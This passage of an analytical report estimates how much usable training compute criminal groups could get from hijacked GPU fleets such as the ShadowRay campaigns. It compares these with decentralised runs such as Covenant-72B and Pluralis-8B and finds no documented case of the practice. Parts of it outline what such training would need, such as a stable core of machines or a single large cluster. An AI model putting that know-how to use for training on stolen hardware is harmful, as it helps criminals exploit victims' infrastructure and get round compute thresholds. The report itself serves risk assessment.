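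Covenant-72B also needed a long period of steady participation. At the reported speed and average number of sites, training on 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 81 days without interruption. The run began in September 2025, according to Templar's *Checkpoint One*, about six months before the announcement. Interruptions may account for some of that time. Fewer participants joined than planned, and the organisers had to extend the training schedule partway through.

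Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. Jack Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that Covenant-72B "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026". OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used less training compute and scores 85.3% on the same test, although OpenAI tested it under different conditions. Another decentralised model, Psyche Consilience, used about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2%, no better than guessing.

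Other teams have since started training models with more parameters than Covenant-72B, but none seems to have used more compute. Cruz describes Orion-100B as the largest distributed pretraining run over the open internet. Its 100 billion parameters were spread over 48 single A100s in five American data centres, but his company stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. That comes to about 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's total. Victor writes in *Bittensor This Week* that a demonstration with 176 billion parameters ran on four nodes. It had reached only about 140 steps when TAO Daily published *Bittensor Is About To Break Its Own AI Record Again*.

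BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan for a trillion-parameter run in May 2026 on the network that had hosted Covenant-72B. The team behind Covenant-72B had left in April, and no completed run seems to have been announced. The network instead held a contest from June to August in which participants took turns improving a 10-billion-parameter model, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Covenant-72B therefore appears to be the largest decentralised run by total compute as of December 2026.

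| Run | Date | Parameters | Hardware at one time | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | About 135 B200s on average | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 48 A100s | 6.6 × 10^20 |
| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 8.6 billion | About 100 smaller GPU machines | 3.1 × 10^22 |

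In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier runs. It found that decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020 and frontier runs fivefold, so the gap was shrinking about fourfold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Decentralised runs have grown more slowly recently. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had about 15 months earlier, or roughly fivefold growth a year, but still only about a thousandth as much as Grok 4.

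Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining because most of the work is generating answers, which machines can do separately. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes to generate answers for further training of an existing 32-billion-parameter model. A thief with scattered GPUs would probably get more out of improving a downloaded model this way than training a new one. However, Kryś, Sharma and Egan note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse on benchmarks than the model it started from, though they weren't sure that decentralised training was the cause.

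### The largest volunteer fleet

Folding@home gives an idea of how many machines people will contribute voluntarily. The project uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move, and at its peak it had about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPUs. Epoch AI puts its top speed at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which over 100 days gives:

2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

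That is twice the European threshold and about the same as GPT-4's training compute. It is also 16 times the speed of the central ShadowRay fleet. The upper limit for the first ShadowRay campaign, 9,300 H100s, would be about one and a half times as fast as Folding@home, which is a reason to doubt that the true figure was close to that limit.

Kryś and colleagues warn against treating Folding@home's speed as a direct measure of how fast it could train AI. Protein simulations mostly use 32-bit arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit. The A100 is 16 times as fast in its 16-bit matrix mode as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so a modern GPU could do many more operations per second in training than in protein folding. But many volunteers had older gaming cards without that mode. Folding@home also gave each computer a separate piece of work, so its speed doesn't reflect the slowdown from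 synchronising a model across computers.

### How a hijacked fleet would differ

Pluralis-8B is the best available test of whether training can work despite mixed hardware and constant departures. The company behind it, Pluralis, had earlier trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer run, in which 330 contributor machines took part over 40 days, with about 60 connected at a time. There were 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Once the company admitted outsiders, the average stay was about three days.

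Training continued and ended with a loss close to that of a comparable run on one cluster. The run processed 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of available computing power, 63% as many as a standard H100 cluster. In smaller tests, Avraham and colleagues found that training worked even when machines differed tenfold in speed. It got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, and it recovered once the system removed the failing machines.

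A hijacked fleet could lose machines at a similar rate, so frequent departures alone wouldn't make training impossible. But Pluralis had a stable core of 44 machines of its own, including all those holding the first and last layers and at least four for every other part of the model. Its own machines also did the averaging. When many contributors left at once, two-thirds of the way through training, the loss recovered within a few thousand steps, or a few days. A criminal group would need a similar core of machines that it was unlikely to lose.

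Pluralis also accepted only machines with a GPU with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. A new machine then spent 500 steps, or about eight hours, catching up before its work counted towards the training. The ShadowRay 2.0 connection that lasted 22 hours would have lost more than a third of its time to catching up.

Hijacked machines have problems that volunteers' machines don't. The owner is usually running something on them already, and in ShadowRay 2.0 the attackers limited themselves to 60% of a cluster. Rival intruders may also be using the same chips. Darktrace's *How attackers abuse the Chinese Nezha monitoring tool* reports that many compromised systems were running their processors at 100%, possibly because other criminals were mining on them. Owners and hosting companies also shut attackers out within hours, days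 or weeks, and a single security update can remove many machines from a hijacked fleet at once.

A criminal group would have one advantage over an open project such as Covenant-72B, whose organisers had to check whether the strangers sending updates were honest, and pay them. A group that controls all of its machines can choose the software on each one and doesn't have to pay anyone, although a machine's owner or a rival could still interfere.

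### From raw to usable FLOP

These results allow a rough discount on the central estimate for the first ShadowRay campaign, 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The raw estimate assumes that the GPUs reach 40% of their peak speed, while the whole Pluralis-8B fleet averaged 24%. That leaves about 60% of the FLOP. Applying Epoch AI's extrapolation to 300 separate clusters gives a threefold loss from averaging so many copies. For owners' work, rival intruders, catching up and sudden removals, a loss of half the remaining time is a plausible assumption, though nobody has measured it. Together:

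4.5 × 10^23 × 0.6 ÷ 3 × 0.5 ≈ 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The 60% figure was measured on a fleet whose owners took part willingly, the threefold loss is an extrapolation, and the one-half figure is a guess. Rahman's simulation provides a check on the first two. In it, 37% of the compute remained useful across 34 sites, while the same extrapolation from the 60% figure gives 30%.

If large models lose nothing from being averaged and the group keeps 80% of its time, about half of the raw FLOP remain usable. If the machines run at half of Pluralis-8B's efficiency and the group keeps only a fifth of its time, 2% remain usable. The table applies these three shares to all four central estimates. The results are approximate because the fleets differ in the number of sites and the memory at each.

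| Campaign | Raw central estimate (FLOP) | Half usable | A tenth usable | A fiftieth usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoeLLM | 1.4 × 10^23 | 7.0 × 10^22 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^21 |
| ShadowRay 2.0 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^22 | 1.9 × 10^22 | 3.8 × 10^21 |
| First ShadowRay | 4.5 × 10^23 | 2.3 × 10^23 | 4.5 × 10^22 | 9.0 × 10^21 |
| Ukraine, January 2024 | 9.0 × 10^23 | 4.5 × 10^23 | 9.0 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^22 |

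If a tenth of each fleet's computing power were usable, only the Ukrainian fleet could supply the 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP used to train EngGPT2, and that fleet may have had no GPUs. Even if half were usable, the first ShadowRay fleet would fall short of the 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP used to train gpt-oss-20b.

Legal thresholds are based on the number of operations a developer performs, regardless of how much they improve the model, so the threefold averaging loss doesn't reduce the total. At its ceiling of 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the first ShadowRay campaign would still have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations after the other two discounts, twice the European threshold. However, the model would have been no better than one trained with about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in a data centre.

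### One large cluster

A single hijacked cluster avoids most of these losses because its machines share a fast internal network. A Ray cluster also comes with software for spreading AI work across its nodes.

The largest cluster in ShadowRay 2.0 accounts for $4 million of the $30 million a year assumed in the central estimate, or 13%. If a fifth of its value was in A100s, as that estimate also assumes, it had about 26 of them. With 60% of the cluster available to the attackers for three months:

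26 A100s × 0.6 × 2,160 hours × 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP per hour ≈ 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP

This is almost as much as the 1.9 × 10^22 usable FLOP from the whole scattered campaign. If the cluster's entire value was in A100s, the total would be 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to train EngGPT2 or INTELLECT-1. One cluster with a few hundred good GPUs could be more useful for training a model than thousands of scattered servers.

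The calculation still assumes 40% utilisation. A cluster built for ordinary data processing might not reach that, because its network could be far slower than one built for training. The group would also depend on a single victim. If the owner of a thousand-node cluster noticed the intrusion, the group would lose the whole cluster at once, and the model too unless it had saved a copy elsewhere.

### Has anyone tried it?

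A search of public reports up to December 2026 found no documented case of anyone training a large model on hijacked GPUs. The closest case is the AWS intrusion of November 2025, in which the attacker ran eight A100s for five minutes. Brucato and Clark found only a training script that relied on missing code, although Security Buzz's *Eight Minutes to Admin* states that the attacker used GPU machines for model training and inference.

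The intruder prepared the machine for AI work. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Is Turning Cloud Break-Ins Into a Race Against the Clock* reports that the set-up included PyTorch, a standard program for training models, and JupyterLab, which lets a user run code through a web page. Both have many other uses, including running finished models. The intruder also used the victim's account to query commercial models, including Claude and DeepSeek R1, according to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026). This gave the intruder immediate access to models far better than any that eight A100s could have trained in a few weeks.

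The lack of a documented case is only moderate evidence that nobody has tried. Investigators know what mining looks like and often search for it, while a small training job on a cluster built for AI could be mistaken for the owner's work. But criminals have little reason to choose training. Those who mine cryptocurrency start earning within minutes and keep their coins when the owner locks them out, while a group that loses its machines halfway through a training run may have nothing to sell.
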